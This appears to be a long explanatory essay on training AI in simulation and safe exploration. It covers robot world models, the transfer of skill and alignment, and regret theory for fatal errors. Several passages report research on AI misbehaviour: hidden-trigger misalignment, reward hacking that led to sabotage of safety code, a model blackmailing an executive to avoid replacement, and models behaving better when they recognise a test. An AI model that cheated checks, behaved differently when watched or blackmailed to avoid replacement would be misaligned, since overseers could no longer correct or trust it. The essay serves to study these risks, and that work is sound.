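Amigo and colleagues trained policies from scratch inside world models and then ran them on three real robots, ten times each. The models had learned from recordings of those robots moving around and handling objects.

| Task | Recorded data | Real successes |
|---|---|---|
| An arm pushes a T-shaped block into position | 4 hours | 9 of 10 |
| A four-legged robot pushes a cube into a goal | 12 hours | 9 of 10 |
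| A humanoid grasps a box and lifts it | 20.9 hours | 8 of 10 |

The quality of the world model made a large difference. When the team used a smaller, less accurate model to generate the practice, the policies failed all 30 real attempts. But a policy that only imitated human demonstrations lifted the box seven times out of ten, so RL had no clear advantage on that task.

To fix the jumping box, the team ran the policies that exploited it on the real humanoid. The box stayed where it was, and the recordings gave the model examples of what happens when a hand closes on nothing. They did this seven times, which added 4.4 of the 20.9 hours. People also used virtual-reality headsets to steer the robots around inside the world models and look for wrong predictions.

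Yin and colleagues included failures in the original recordings. One AI model generated tasks for a robot arm, and another controlled the arm as it handled objects for 30 hours in total, partly overnight. The arm missed, slipped and knocked things over, but software limits kept its movements within a safe area. RL inside the resulting world model raised real success rates by up to 65%. The world model was also useful for testing, since its predicted success rates for 18 policies had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones.

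Even with simulation, both projects needed real failures. The robots made a limited number of harmless ones, and the world model turned them into far more practice. This approach wouldn't work for a task where even the first few failures are unacceptable.

Simulators can also produce examples for a robot to imitate. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid trained on 100 simulated demonstrations per task succeeded 43.3% of the time in the real world, about the same as with 100 real ones (46.7%). Simulated demonstrations were easier to produce in large numbers and in many different layouts, and with 800 of them the robot succeeded 66.7% of the time. The advantage over real data was larger when the researchers moved the robot, the table or the objects, with success rates of 69% for simulated data and 23% for real data.

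### Rare accidents on the road

Some accidents are too rare and too dangerous for self-driving cars to learn from on public roads, but developers can run the same near-collision a thousand times in a simulator in a few hours.

Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that was trained on a large, varied set of videos and generates interactive 3D scenes. Waymo then trained it further to produce what the car's cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) would record. Engineers can type a request for a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant on the road. They can also replay a real drive and change what the car did, for instance to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. The company says its software drives billions of miles in simulation, compared with nearly 200 million on real roads.

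Learning from general video is a sensible way around the lack of data. Waymo can simulate an elephant on the road without any of its cars having met one, if enough people have filmed elephants. This should help most with recognising strange objects, where appearance matters most. It is less clear that a convincing video of a flooded street also gets the tyres' grip right, or that a simulated wrong-way driver swerves as a frightened person would. Waymo showed examples but published no benchmark results or independent evaluation, as The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out.

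A simulator like this also can't show how often an accident happens. It can show that a car handles a wrong-way driver in 99% of simulated cases, but to estimate the number of deaths, the company also needs data from real roads on how often its cars will meet such drivers.

### Where nobody has data

Developers most want a simulator for situations that are too new or too dangerous to try, but they also have the fewest real results from those situations to check it against. Nobody has recordings of a technology that doesn't exist yet or of a disaster that has never happened. A world model will still produce predictions about these situations, and they may look as convincing as its predictions about familiar ones.

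Simulators can sometimes rely on known physics, as they did with the unusual plasma shapes. This helps less when the important processes are poorly understood, or when the result depends on how people will react.

The usual reply is that a few well-chosen real tests can correct the simulator. This works best when the developers know the form of the equations and are missing only a few numbers. Suppose that a robot has to push boxes across a level floor. A box that starts sliding at speed v and stops after a distance d gives the friction coefficient directly,

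μ = v²/(2 × 9.8 × d),

with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. If the floor might slope, one slide can't separate the slope from the friction, but a second slide in the opposite direction can. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) found the same pattern in a more systematic comparison. When measurements could determine the unknown properties, a few of them closed most of the gap, and training on the measured values worked better than randomising around them. No number of slides will correct a simulator that leaves out the wind, unless someone notices that the results don't fit.

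Real tests also readily catch policies that exploit flaws in the simulator. A policy that relies on a box jumping into its hand will fail almost every time on a real robot, so one or two attempts are enough to expose it. A rare hazard that the simulator leaves out is much harder to catch because it may take many real tests to appear, which is also why test driving can't quickly show that a car is safe.

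When a dangerous situation is far from anything developers have tried, they can approach it in small steps and correct the simulator after each one. The TCV team did this with its 20% increase in current. But small steps can be risky if the system changes abruptly. Wang and colleagues report that at JET, a much larger tokamak in Britain, raising the current by about 15% increased the share of pulses that ended in a collapse from roughly 20% to 50%.

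The machine also has to survive the tests. Several plasmas collapsed on TCV while the team was improving its model, and the machine could run again afterwards. Future tokamaks such as ITER will hold far more energy, so they can tolerate fewer collapses. Wang and colleagues expect operators to start these machines at low power and retrain their models as they increase the power.

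## From safe training tasks to dangerous real ones

AI developers often train a system on tasks where failures do little harm, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises, then give it work where mistakes matter. This goes well only if the system has the skill to do the new work and behaves as well there as it did in training. Skill can carry over without good conduct, just as someone who learned to drive with an instructor may handle a car well alone but start speeding.

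### Yudkowsky's dilemma

*AGI Ruin*, which MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded) publishes on its website, is a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to kill everyone. Items 10 and 11 contain a dilemma about training. Together with the other items it relies on, the argument goes like this:

1. Someone has to use an AI for a task big enough to stop other developers from building a deadly one (items 5 to 7).
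2. Such a task is about as hard as building nanotechnology, and a million failed attempts at that would be too expensive (item 11).
3. The AI's ability therefore has to carry over from cheaper tasks that are very different from the real one (item 11).
4. Developers can't train alignment by letting a dangerous AI fail and then correcting it, because the failure would kill them (item 10).
5. Alignment therefore also has to carry over, from safe training to dangerous work (items 10 and 11).
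6. Skill carries over further than alignment does (items 21 and 22).

An AI can do the real task only if its abilities extend far beyond its training, to situations where nobody has tested its alignment.

The first five steps show only that alignment has to carry over. Someone could accept them all and still be optimistic, so the pessimistic conclusion depends on step 6.

Step 2 depends on attempts being costly, so good simulators or very cheap experiments would weaken it. Step 4 would hold even if attempts were free, and a simulator could help with it only if the AI couldn't tell the simulator from the real world.

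Step 1 is the easiest to reject, because governments might restrain reckless developers by law or treaty, without any AI doing something drastic. Yudkowsky replies in item 4 that this only delays the danger unless progress in computer hardware and software stops everywhere. But most of the argument holds without step 1, because companies want AI for ambitious research whether or not it would stop their rivals.

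### Research means learning after training

In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) apply a similar argument to AI that could carry out a research project on the scale of curing cancer or building the first atomic bomb. Such a project needs facts and methods that nobody has when it begins. The scientists who built the bomb, for example, had to invent new ways to do complicated calculations. An AI would have to learn such facts and methods after its initial training, so its skills and options would keep changing while it worked.

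A person could decide what the AI learns next. Barnett and Gillen think this would be safer but much too slow, because the person would have to understand both the problem and the gaps in the AI's abilities. If the person approves whatever the AI asks for, the AI is still directing its own learning.

They then argue that training on behaviour leaves an AI's goals uncertain, because different inner workings can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an AI is learning to solve puzzles, and training punishes it for cheating by hacking the program that checks its solutions. The AI might learn not to cheat, or it might come to believe, falsely, that hacking never works. It would behave the same way in either case until it found out that hacking does work.

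In another example, developers train a chess program to win and to keep its bishops far apart. The program follows the bishop rule when it looks only a few moves ahead, but when it searches further, it finds winning moves that break the rule.

Novel research almost certainly requires new learning. AI systems already do some learning without any change to their weights, as GPT-6 Astra did when it kept notes on unfamiliar games. It is less clear how often new knowledge would change an AI's conduct. A chemist who learns a new technique doesn't usually become more willing to steal. Barnett and Gillen show how such a change could happen, but only through thought experiments, and they say that mistakes in their report could plausibly change its conclusions dramatically.

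### How far skill carries over

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the model Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone and tested it on other subjects. One version learned by RL, with a reward for correct answers, and another learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model.

| Test (score out of 100) | Before training | After RL | After imitation |
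|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Both versions became much better at mathematics, but only the RL version improved at programming. Some of the gains may come from learning how to present an answer, because the original model was a text predictor that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

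Later work found a less regular pattern. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues used RL to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, with about 1.6 million attempts per model. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training helped with programming but not with everything else. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics carried over to other mathematics tests, but not readily to code, science or logic, and the largest models got worse at a logic puzzle.

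Cheng and colleagues think that RL mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. They compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model might have used some of those strategies with more attempts.

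Their theory also explains how practice can make a model worse at something else. In a simple version with one training task, suppose that training multiplies the probability of strategy z by r(z). On a new task, the theory multiplies that strategy's probability by

r(z)^c,

and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here c measures how much the two tasks overlap in the model's internal representation.

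Suppose a model starts out using strategies A and B equally often on both tasks, and training raises A to 90% on the first task. Then r is 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The overlap determines how much of this preference carries over to the new task. If the overlap is 0.5, the model will use A 75% of the time there. Whether that helps depends on which strategy works on the new task. If only A works, the model's success rate rises from 50% to 75%. If only B works, it falls to 25%.

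This evidence partly supports step 3 of the dilemma. Skill carries over to tasks a model never practised, though developers can't easily predict which ones. But the new tasks in these experiments were much closer to the training tasks than nanotechnology is to practice problems, and the models were small and narrowly trained.

### Dangerous skills that nobody trained

If a dangerous skill can arise by transfer, developers can't prevent it just by avoiding dangerous training. Yudkowsky makes this point in item 8 of *AGI Ruin*, where his example is that an AI able to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Similarly, finding a security flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

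Cheng and colleagues found that training the Qwen model on mathematics raised its single-attempt success rate on BoxNet, a puzzle it had never practised, from 3.8% to 9.9%. When the model had 1,024 attempts at each problem, the share it solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%. BoxNet is harmless, but a dangerous skill could improve in the same way. Developers therefore need to test for dangerous skills they never meant to teach, and to repeat the tests even after training that looks harmless. They can often do this safely, for instance by having a model attack a copy of a program on an isolated computer.

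Leaving dangerous material out of the training data can still help when a skill depends on particular facts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text relevant to biological threats from the pre-training data of several small models. The models were then hard to teach this material, even with 10,000 steps of further training on it. But they could still use the information when it was in the prompt, so filtering gives less protection when a system can search the internet.

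### Whether alignment carries over as far

Yudkowsky's main argument for step 6 is that experience corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. An engineer with a wrong theory of bridges will see a bridge fall, but no such failure corrects a goal that matches the intended one throughout training and differs from it elsewhere. He also thinks general problem-solving has a fairly simple core that works in almost any field, and that alignment has no comparable core.

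Soares's usual example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but once people were clever enough, they invented contraception. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts a similar failure when an AI starts to work really well far outside its training.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the optimists' case that people usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes has no idea how to make a super-plague, for example, but is firmly against making one. An AI could likewise learn preferences about things that nobody can do yet. Quintin Pope, one of the optimists, adds that developers can already study the likely sources of new abilities by experimenting on current systems (quoted in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides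 No Evidence*).

Byrnes thinks the answer depends largely on how closely people supervise the AI. If they follow each discovery, they can say what they want as new options appear. An AI that comes up with ideas, judges them and builds on the results by itself creates its own distribution shift. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic because he expects the most useful AI to work this way. But he agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to be a close guide. Developers can at least try to inspect an AI's internals and correct it partway through, which evolution couldn't do with people.

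### How bad conduct spreads

Some experiments have tested directly whether behavior learned in one task carries over to others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave people. The original model gave none.

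The flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause this. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the misconduct didn't spread. This suggests that the model learned something broader from the deception, roughly that it was the kind of assistant that harms its users.

Betley's team also trained a version on examples in which the code was flawed only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. That model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it. A developer who didn't know about the trigger would probably have concluded that the model was safe.

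Cheating during RL can have a similar effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program before the tests could fail. They then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. It learned to cheat, and also began to do harmful things that training had never rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

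The team then gave the model ordinary safety training based on conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved on longer tasks that used software tools. This is a small example of what Yudkowsky fears, since good conduct didn't carry over to a different kind of work.

The researchers also found that preventing the cheating and making safety training more varied were effective remedies. A third was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%, presumably because it no longer learned to associate cheating with being bad. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to undo the damage in a model trained on insecure code.

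These experiments show that misconduct can spread, but they don't show how often it does in normal training. Betley's team deliberately trained on bad examples, and Anthropic's team chose tasks it knew were easy to cheat on. The evidence that the remedies work also comes from models that could be tested without danger.

Good conduct can also carry over to new situations. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the model o3 to reason about a rule against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or hiding information. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But it is hard to know which lesson a model has learned and where it will apply it.

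### When a model recognises a test

o3 may have improved partly because it recognised the tests. The model often mentioned in its written reasoning that someone might be testing it. The researchers altered the reasoning to add or remove such remarks, and covert actions were less common when the model believed it was in a test.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) tested models on 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

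In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company that planned to replace it, and gave it emails it could use to blackmail the executive responsible. The researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the cases where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that the situation was a test. The belief may not have caused the difference, because cases that seemed more real may have differed in other ways.

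Still, a gap like that could make a test very misleading. Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate a when it thinks a situation is real and at rate b when it thinks it is a test, and that it recognises a share r of all tests. The developer then measures a rate of

rb + (1 − r)a.

If a model had Claude's two rates and recognised 90% of tests, its measured rate would be about 11%, while its rate in real use could be 55%. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference.

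### Carlsmith's four steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), describes what it would take to get from safe situations to dangerous ones. He calls a situation a "dangerous input" if it gives an AI a real chance to escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Developers can train and test only on safe inputs, but the AI's good conduct has to hold on the dangerous ones. He divides the problem into four steps:

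1. Get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, and check accurately that it does.
2. Make sure it isn't faking good conduct to mislead the people testing it.
3. Rule out other reasons why it might stop following instructions on dangerous inputs.
4. Give it instructions that forbid escaping, sabotage and the like.

He expects the last step to be comparatively easy. Checking behaviour may become very hard once an AI does work that people can't follow. But he thinks faking is probably the hardest problem, because an AI that fakes well enough behaves just like a safe one.

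One way to look for faking is to make an AI believe that it has a chance to escape when it doesn't. This may fail because, as the experiments on test recognition show, an AI may be able to tell that it is being tested. Carlsmith adds that some dangerous situations, such as those that depend on new technology, may be especially hard to imitate. Training an AI until it passes such a test is also risky, because the AI may learn to hide its intentions better. Using the test only as a check reduces that risk.

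For step 3, he imagines an AI with a button that would give it more computing power. Its developers don't want it to press the button, even the first time it talks to a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They could train it with fans of some teams, test it with fans of others, and be fairly confident that it would also behave well with Dolphins fans. If the AI isn't faking good behavior, success with several new groups is good evidence about the next one. But a real chance to seize power may not resemble any change that developers can test in advance.

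Carlsmith also gives reasons for hope. The AI has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not on every imaginable one. People trust close friends not to kill them, even though the friends have never had an easy opportunity. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he takes some comfort from how well current systems handle unfamiliar situations. He also thinks that an AI that learned to cheat on tasks wouldn't necessarily try to take over the world. That is true, but the Anthropic experiment suggests that learning to cheat can lead to worse behavior.

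### Narrow tools

Developers could also avoid the dilemma by building narrow systems. AlphaFold, for example, only predicts protein shapes, so it doesn't need to behave well in business negotiations. Barnett and Gillen agree that an AI can easily be both safe and useful for tasks such as writing fairly simple code.

They doubt that narrow systems would speed up research very much, because the work that the systems can't do would hold everything else back. If AI did a share f of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go

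1/(1 − f)

times as fast. A 30-fold speed-up would require AI to do about 97% of the work. However, even at 80% research would go five times as fast, which would be enormously valuable. Barnett and Gillen's objection applies only to people who want far more than that.

Eric Drexler has proposed combining many narrow systems to do broader work. Carlsmith compares such a group to a company whose employees write down their plans for a supervisor to read. He expects the group to cost more than a single system trained as a whole, and warns that capable components might coordinate in ways that people can't see. Yudkowsky objects that a developer who builds only weak, safe systems doesn't stop a less careful one from building something stronger. This supports wider rules on AI development, but it doesn't show that narrow tools are unsafe for their users.

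### Extending ability in small steps

Carlsmith wants developers to avoid making an AI more capable and giving it dangerous options at the same time. They should first raise its abilities where it can do no serious harm, then test it thoroughly, and only then give it more freedom. He gives the example of trusting a kind person with your money, which would be much riskier if you had just given that person an untested intelligence-enhancing drug.

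Each generation of AI could also help align the next, so no single system would have to stay aligned from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If one generation behaves well when it has dangerous options, that is some evidence that the method works.

Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only once an AI is already dangerous. For example, an AI won't seriously consider overpowering its developers until it has a chance of succeeding. He also expects abilities to jump quickly at some point, so that many problems appear at once. Small steps help less in that case, and developers may not know which one matters. Carlsmith accepts that the range of safe tests shrinks as an AI becomes more capable. A very persuasive AI, for instance, might be dangerous even to talk to.

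Small risks also add up over many steps, as they do over repeated attempts. If one large leap had an 80% chance of going well, twenty small, independent steps would be safer only if each had less than about a 1.1% chance of an irreversible error. The early steps may easily meet that standard, because people can correct a weak system that misbehaves. The later steps are harder to judge, because the system can do more damage and may be better at recognising tests.

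## What theory says about exploring without a fatal error

Small steps are safe only if none of them is fatal, and developers would like to know that in advance. Theorists have proved several results about when a learner can avoid fatal errors. The learner always needs something besides experience: prior knowledge, a way to undo its errors, a safe way to do nothing, or someone to ask.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

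*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which a learner must press one of two buttons it has never pressed before. One leads to a high reward at every later step, the other leads to no reward ever again, and the learner can't go back afterwards.

Theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, which is the reward that a good policy would have earned minus the reward that the learner earned. Suppose that Heaven pays 1 per step, Hell pays 0, and the learner presses the left button with probability p. If Heaven is on the right, the learner goes to Hell with probability p. If Heaven is on the left, it goes to Hell with probability 1 − p. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, so over T later steps its expected regret is at least

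T/2

in one of the two worlds. A more intelligent learner would do no better, because nothing it has seen before pressing differs between the two worlds.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar example. A learner earns a reward of 1 per step as long as it chooses action a, but falls into a permanent trap if it ever chooses b. In a second world, the effects of a and b are swapped. Kosoy points out that learning methods with general guarantees tend to enter every trap they come across, because they keep trying random actions.

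Those guarantees are still correct, because they either assume that traps don't exist or don't penalize the learner for falling into one. One way to leave out the penalty is to compare the learner only with the best it could do from its current state. A learner in Hell then gets a perfect score, since no other action would earn it more reward.

### An agent that has to try everything

Even that lenient standard can be deadly, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved. Their theorem needs four definitions:

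- **Value** is the average reward that an agent can expect from now on, on a scale from 0 to 1, with less weight on the distant future.
- A **strongly asymptotically optimal** agent eventually does as well as possible from its current position. More exactly, the gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero, with probability 1, in every environment that a computer program could describe.
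- An event is **accessible infinitely often** if a recognisable kind of situation keeps coming up in which the agent could make the event happen, within a fixed number of steps and with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible.
- The **No Heaven** assumption says that the agent's value in its real environment never approaches 1. It may sometimes get the maximum reward, but it can't get nearly the maximum forever.

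Under the No Heaven assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost this ability "incapacitated", because an agent that can do much in the real world can almost always find some way to destroy itself.

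The proof is short enough to sketch:

1. Suppose that the agent presses an unmarked button ten times and then never again, although it has endless opportunities.
2. Some possible environment looks exactly like the real one up to that point but pays the maximum reward forever after the eleventh press. The agent would see the same things there and behave in the same way, so it would miss that reward forever. But then it isn't optimal in every environment.
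3. The agent therefore has to keep pressing. If each press destroys it with probability at least e, its chance of surviving m presses is at most (1 − e)^m, which goes to zero.

The theorem applies to any course of action, even one that looks foolish. A similar result holds for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

This doesn't mean that any particular AI system will destroy itself. The theorem puts no limit on how long the fatal attempt takes to happen, so it might take longer than the age of the universe. The theorem also applies only to agents that are guaranteed to succeed in every computable environment, and nobody has proved anything like that about commercial AI systems. Those systems can still make fatal errors for other reasons.

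The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that gets a reward of 0.5 per step from a familiar action. Another action gives no reward until some unknown time and 1 per step after that, and the agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that it will never give any. Trying the new action once at the start is worthwhile, because doing so has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Trying again would then have an expected value below 0.5, so the agent stops trying it.

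Stopping is reasonable, but the agent may never find something good. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

### Resets and safe starting policies

Resets make Heaven or Hell easy. The learner presses a button, finds out what it does, and presses the right one in every later run, so it wastes at most one of 1,000 runs. Most guarantees in RL assume either regular resets or an environment where the learner can always get back to where it was.

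This approach requires errors to be reversible, which they can be in a simulator but not when a robot might injure someone. People can sometimes make an environment safer before the learner enters it. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents trying to make sure that their children might break an arm but not their neck.

A second option is to begin with a policy already known to be safe and depart from it only when the learner has earned enough reward to absorb the possible loss. Suppose the starting policy earns 1 per step, and the learner has to keep at least 90% of what that policy would have earned in total. After nine ordinary steps, it can try one experiment that earns nothing, because it will still have nine of the ten the starting policy would have earned. An experiment that might lose 1,000 has to wait for about 10,000 ordinary steps, and one that might be fatal can never be allowed,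 however many ordinary steps come first.

Someone also has to supply the safe policy. That is realistic for a chemical plant that has run for years, but much less so for a technology that nobody has built.

### Limits on expected harm

In constrained RL, designers count harm separately from reward, and the learner must keep expected harm below a limit. The learning method usually combines a safe starting policy with a known maximum for the damage an experiment can do.

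Suppose that the starting policy causes 2 units of harm per run on average, the limit is 5, and no policy can cause more than 100. The learner can then try an untested policy with probability q as long as

2(1 − q) + 100q ≤ 5.

This allows q to be about 3%, or one run in 33. If the worst possible harm were a million units, the learner could experiment only about once in 330,000 runs. If the harm had no upper limit, the learner couldn't experiment at all.

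The learner also needs the margin between 2 and 5, because without it there would be no room to experiment. These methods therefore need a starting policy that is safer than the limit requires. In their 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues note that two leading results of this kind also rely on regular resets and on the learner being able to observe the harm it causes.

A limit on average harm can still permit disasters. In the example, the learner would stay within its limit even if every experiment caused the full 100 units of harm.

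### Inferring safety from nearby tests

If a bridge holds a ten-tonne lorry comfortably, it will probably hold one that weighs ten and a half. SafeOpt, a method Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, turns this reasoning into a rule. It assumes that a small change in a setting can't cause a large change in safety, and it needs at least one setting already known to be safe.

Suppose that an engineer uses SafeOpt to tune a drone with a dial, and that the drone will crash if its stability score drops below 5. Tests at setting 10 show that the score there is at least 7. If the score can change by at most 0.5 per notch, then a setting d notches away has a score of at least

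7 − 0.5d,

so every setting from 6 to 14 is safe. The engineer can now test setting 14. If the score there is at least 6.5, the safe range extends to 17. SafeOpt chooses tests that might reveal a better setting or extend the safe range, and its guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

The method can't cross a range of dangerous settings. If the best setting is 40 but the drone would crash anywhere between 20 and 30, the engineer will never reach 40. The assumed limit on how fast safety changes also has to be right. If the score could really change by 2 per notch, only the settings from 9 to 11 would have been safe to try, and the test at 14 might have destroyed the drone. Tokamak operators face the same danger when a small increase in current causes many more collapses.

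### Doing nothing

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Sarah Liaw and Plaut study a learner that can refuse to act. In each round, the learner sees a situation and either abstains, which earns 0, or follows a policy it learned earlier, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from that situation.

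The algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar situation and always abstains outside it. Inside, it divides the space into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the results show that the policy is harmful there. The boundary's distance from the familiar situation limits how bad a mistake inside it can be. For a run of T rounds, the boundary is ln T away, which is about 14 for a million rounds. If the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the average regret per round goes to zero as the run gets longer.

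They also proved that this is impossible when every situation is far from anything familiar. Suppose that a run lasts 1,000 rounds, every situation is 1,000 units away from the familiar one, and L is 1. The policy could still earn 1 every round in one possible world and lose 999 every round in another. The learner can't find out which world it is in without acting. If it never acts, it misses out on a total of 1,000 in the good world, and if it acts even once, it loses 999 in the bad one. In one of the two worlds, its regret therefore grows at least in proportion to the length of the run.

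The learner can still be perfectly safe in that case by always abstaining, but it will never learn anything. This is a problem for anyone who wants an AI system to do something new without human help. But the result assumes that the learner can judge a new situation only by its distance from earlier experience. A good theory can sometimes predict what happens far from that experience, as it did for the unusual plasma shapes on TCV.

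Abstaining also has to be safe. A program that reads X-rays can leave a difficult one to a doctor, but a self-driving car can't safely stop acting in the middle of a motorway. Liaw and Plaut's model also contains no strictly permanent errors, since a long enough run can make up for any single loss. They suggest studying permanent traps next.

### Asking a mentor

A mentor who knows which button leads to Heaven can press it for the learner. In Kosoy's version, the learner can hand over any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves, and then repeats these steps:

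1. It picks a hypothesis at random, favouring those that fit its experience, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters a trap.
3. If not, it lets the advisor act.
4. It updates its beliefs and drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

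The advisor only needs to never enter a trap and to have at least some small chance of taking the best action in every state. The learner can eventually do much better than the advisor. If the learner cares about roughly the next h steps, its regret grows like h^(3/4) and the number of times it asks for advice grows like h^(1/4). For a million steps, ignoring constants, regret is about 32,000 and the learner asks about 32 times.

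But those "constants" can be very large. With N hypotheses, the limit on regret includes a factor of N^1.5, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. The limit would then exceed the most reward the learner could get in a million steps. Kosoy's proof also requires a finite number of states, whereas a robot in the real world never sees exactly the same scene twice.

### Why a mentor isn't enough

When there are infinitely many possible situations, a learner has to guess what the mentor would do in the ones it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2024 that, in the worst case, if a learner asks about a shrinking share of its decisions, its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100% as the run gets longer, even when the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

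Their proof hides a small risk in a great many places. Suppose that the possible situations form a line with 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Which one is safe varies at random, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about the next. The learner makes a million decisions, asks 1,000 questions and gets no other feedback. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the learner will be wrong in about half of them. That means some 450,000 risky decisions, and its chance of surviving them all is

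(1 − 1/40,000)^450,000 ≈ 0.000013,

or about one in 77,000.

No real mentor behaves like this. A surgeon's choices follow from a limited number of principles, so her answer in one case helps predict her answers in many others. Plaut and colleagues showed that a learner can avoid catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn in a setting where errors are harmless. This result doesn't cover everything an AI system should do, because a learner that only avoids catastrophe may not accomplish much.

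### Becoming safe and self-sufficient

In a 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended this to earning reward. Their learner gets a single run of T steps, with no resets and possibly infinitely many situations. It has to earn nearly as much as the mentor would have from the same starting point, while needing the mentor less and less.

Besides a learnable mentor, the proof needs an assumption they call local generalization. If the mentor chose an action in one situation, then taking that action in a similar situation should be almost as good as what the mentor would do there. More exactly, if the two situations are a distance D apart, copying the old action changes the probability of any outcome at the next step by at most

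L × D,

for some fixed number L. For example, a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray probably calls for much the same treatment as a 3.1-millimetre one. If the risk of cancer jumped sharply at 3 millimetres, a good description of the two spots would have to treat them as far apart. The learner doesn't need to know L or have the full description, but it does need to know how far a new situation is from relevant old ones.

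At each step, the learner does the following:

1. It uses the mentor's earlier answers to predict what the mentor would do now.
2. It looks for a similar situation, within a distance r, in which it asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action.
3. If it finds none, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does.
4. If it finds one, it takes the predicted action. Occasionally it also asks a question at random to improve its predictions.

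A wrong prediction does little damage, because the learner acts on it only if the mentor took the same action in a nearby situation. Each mistake therefore adds at most L × r to the risk. Asking more questions at random makes mistakes rarer. A smaller r makes each mistake less dangerous, but the learner must then ask more questions about unfamiliar situations.

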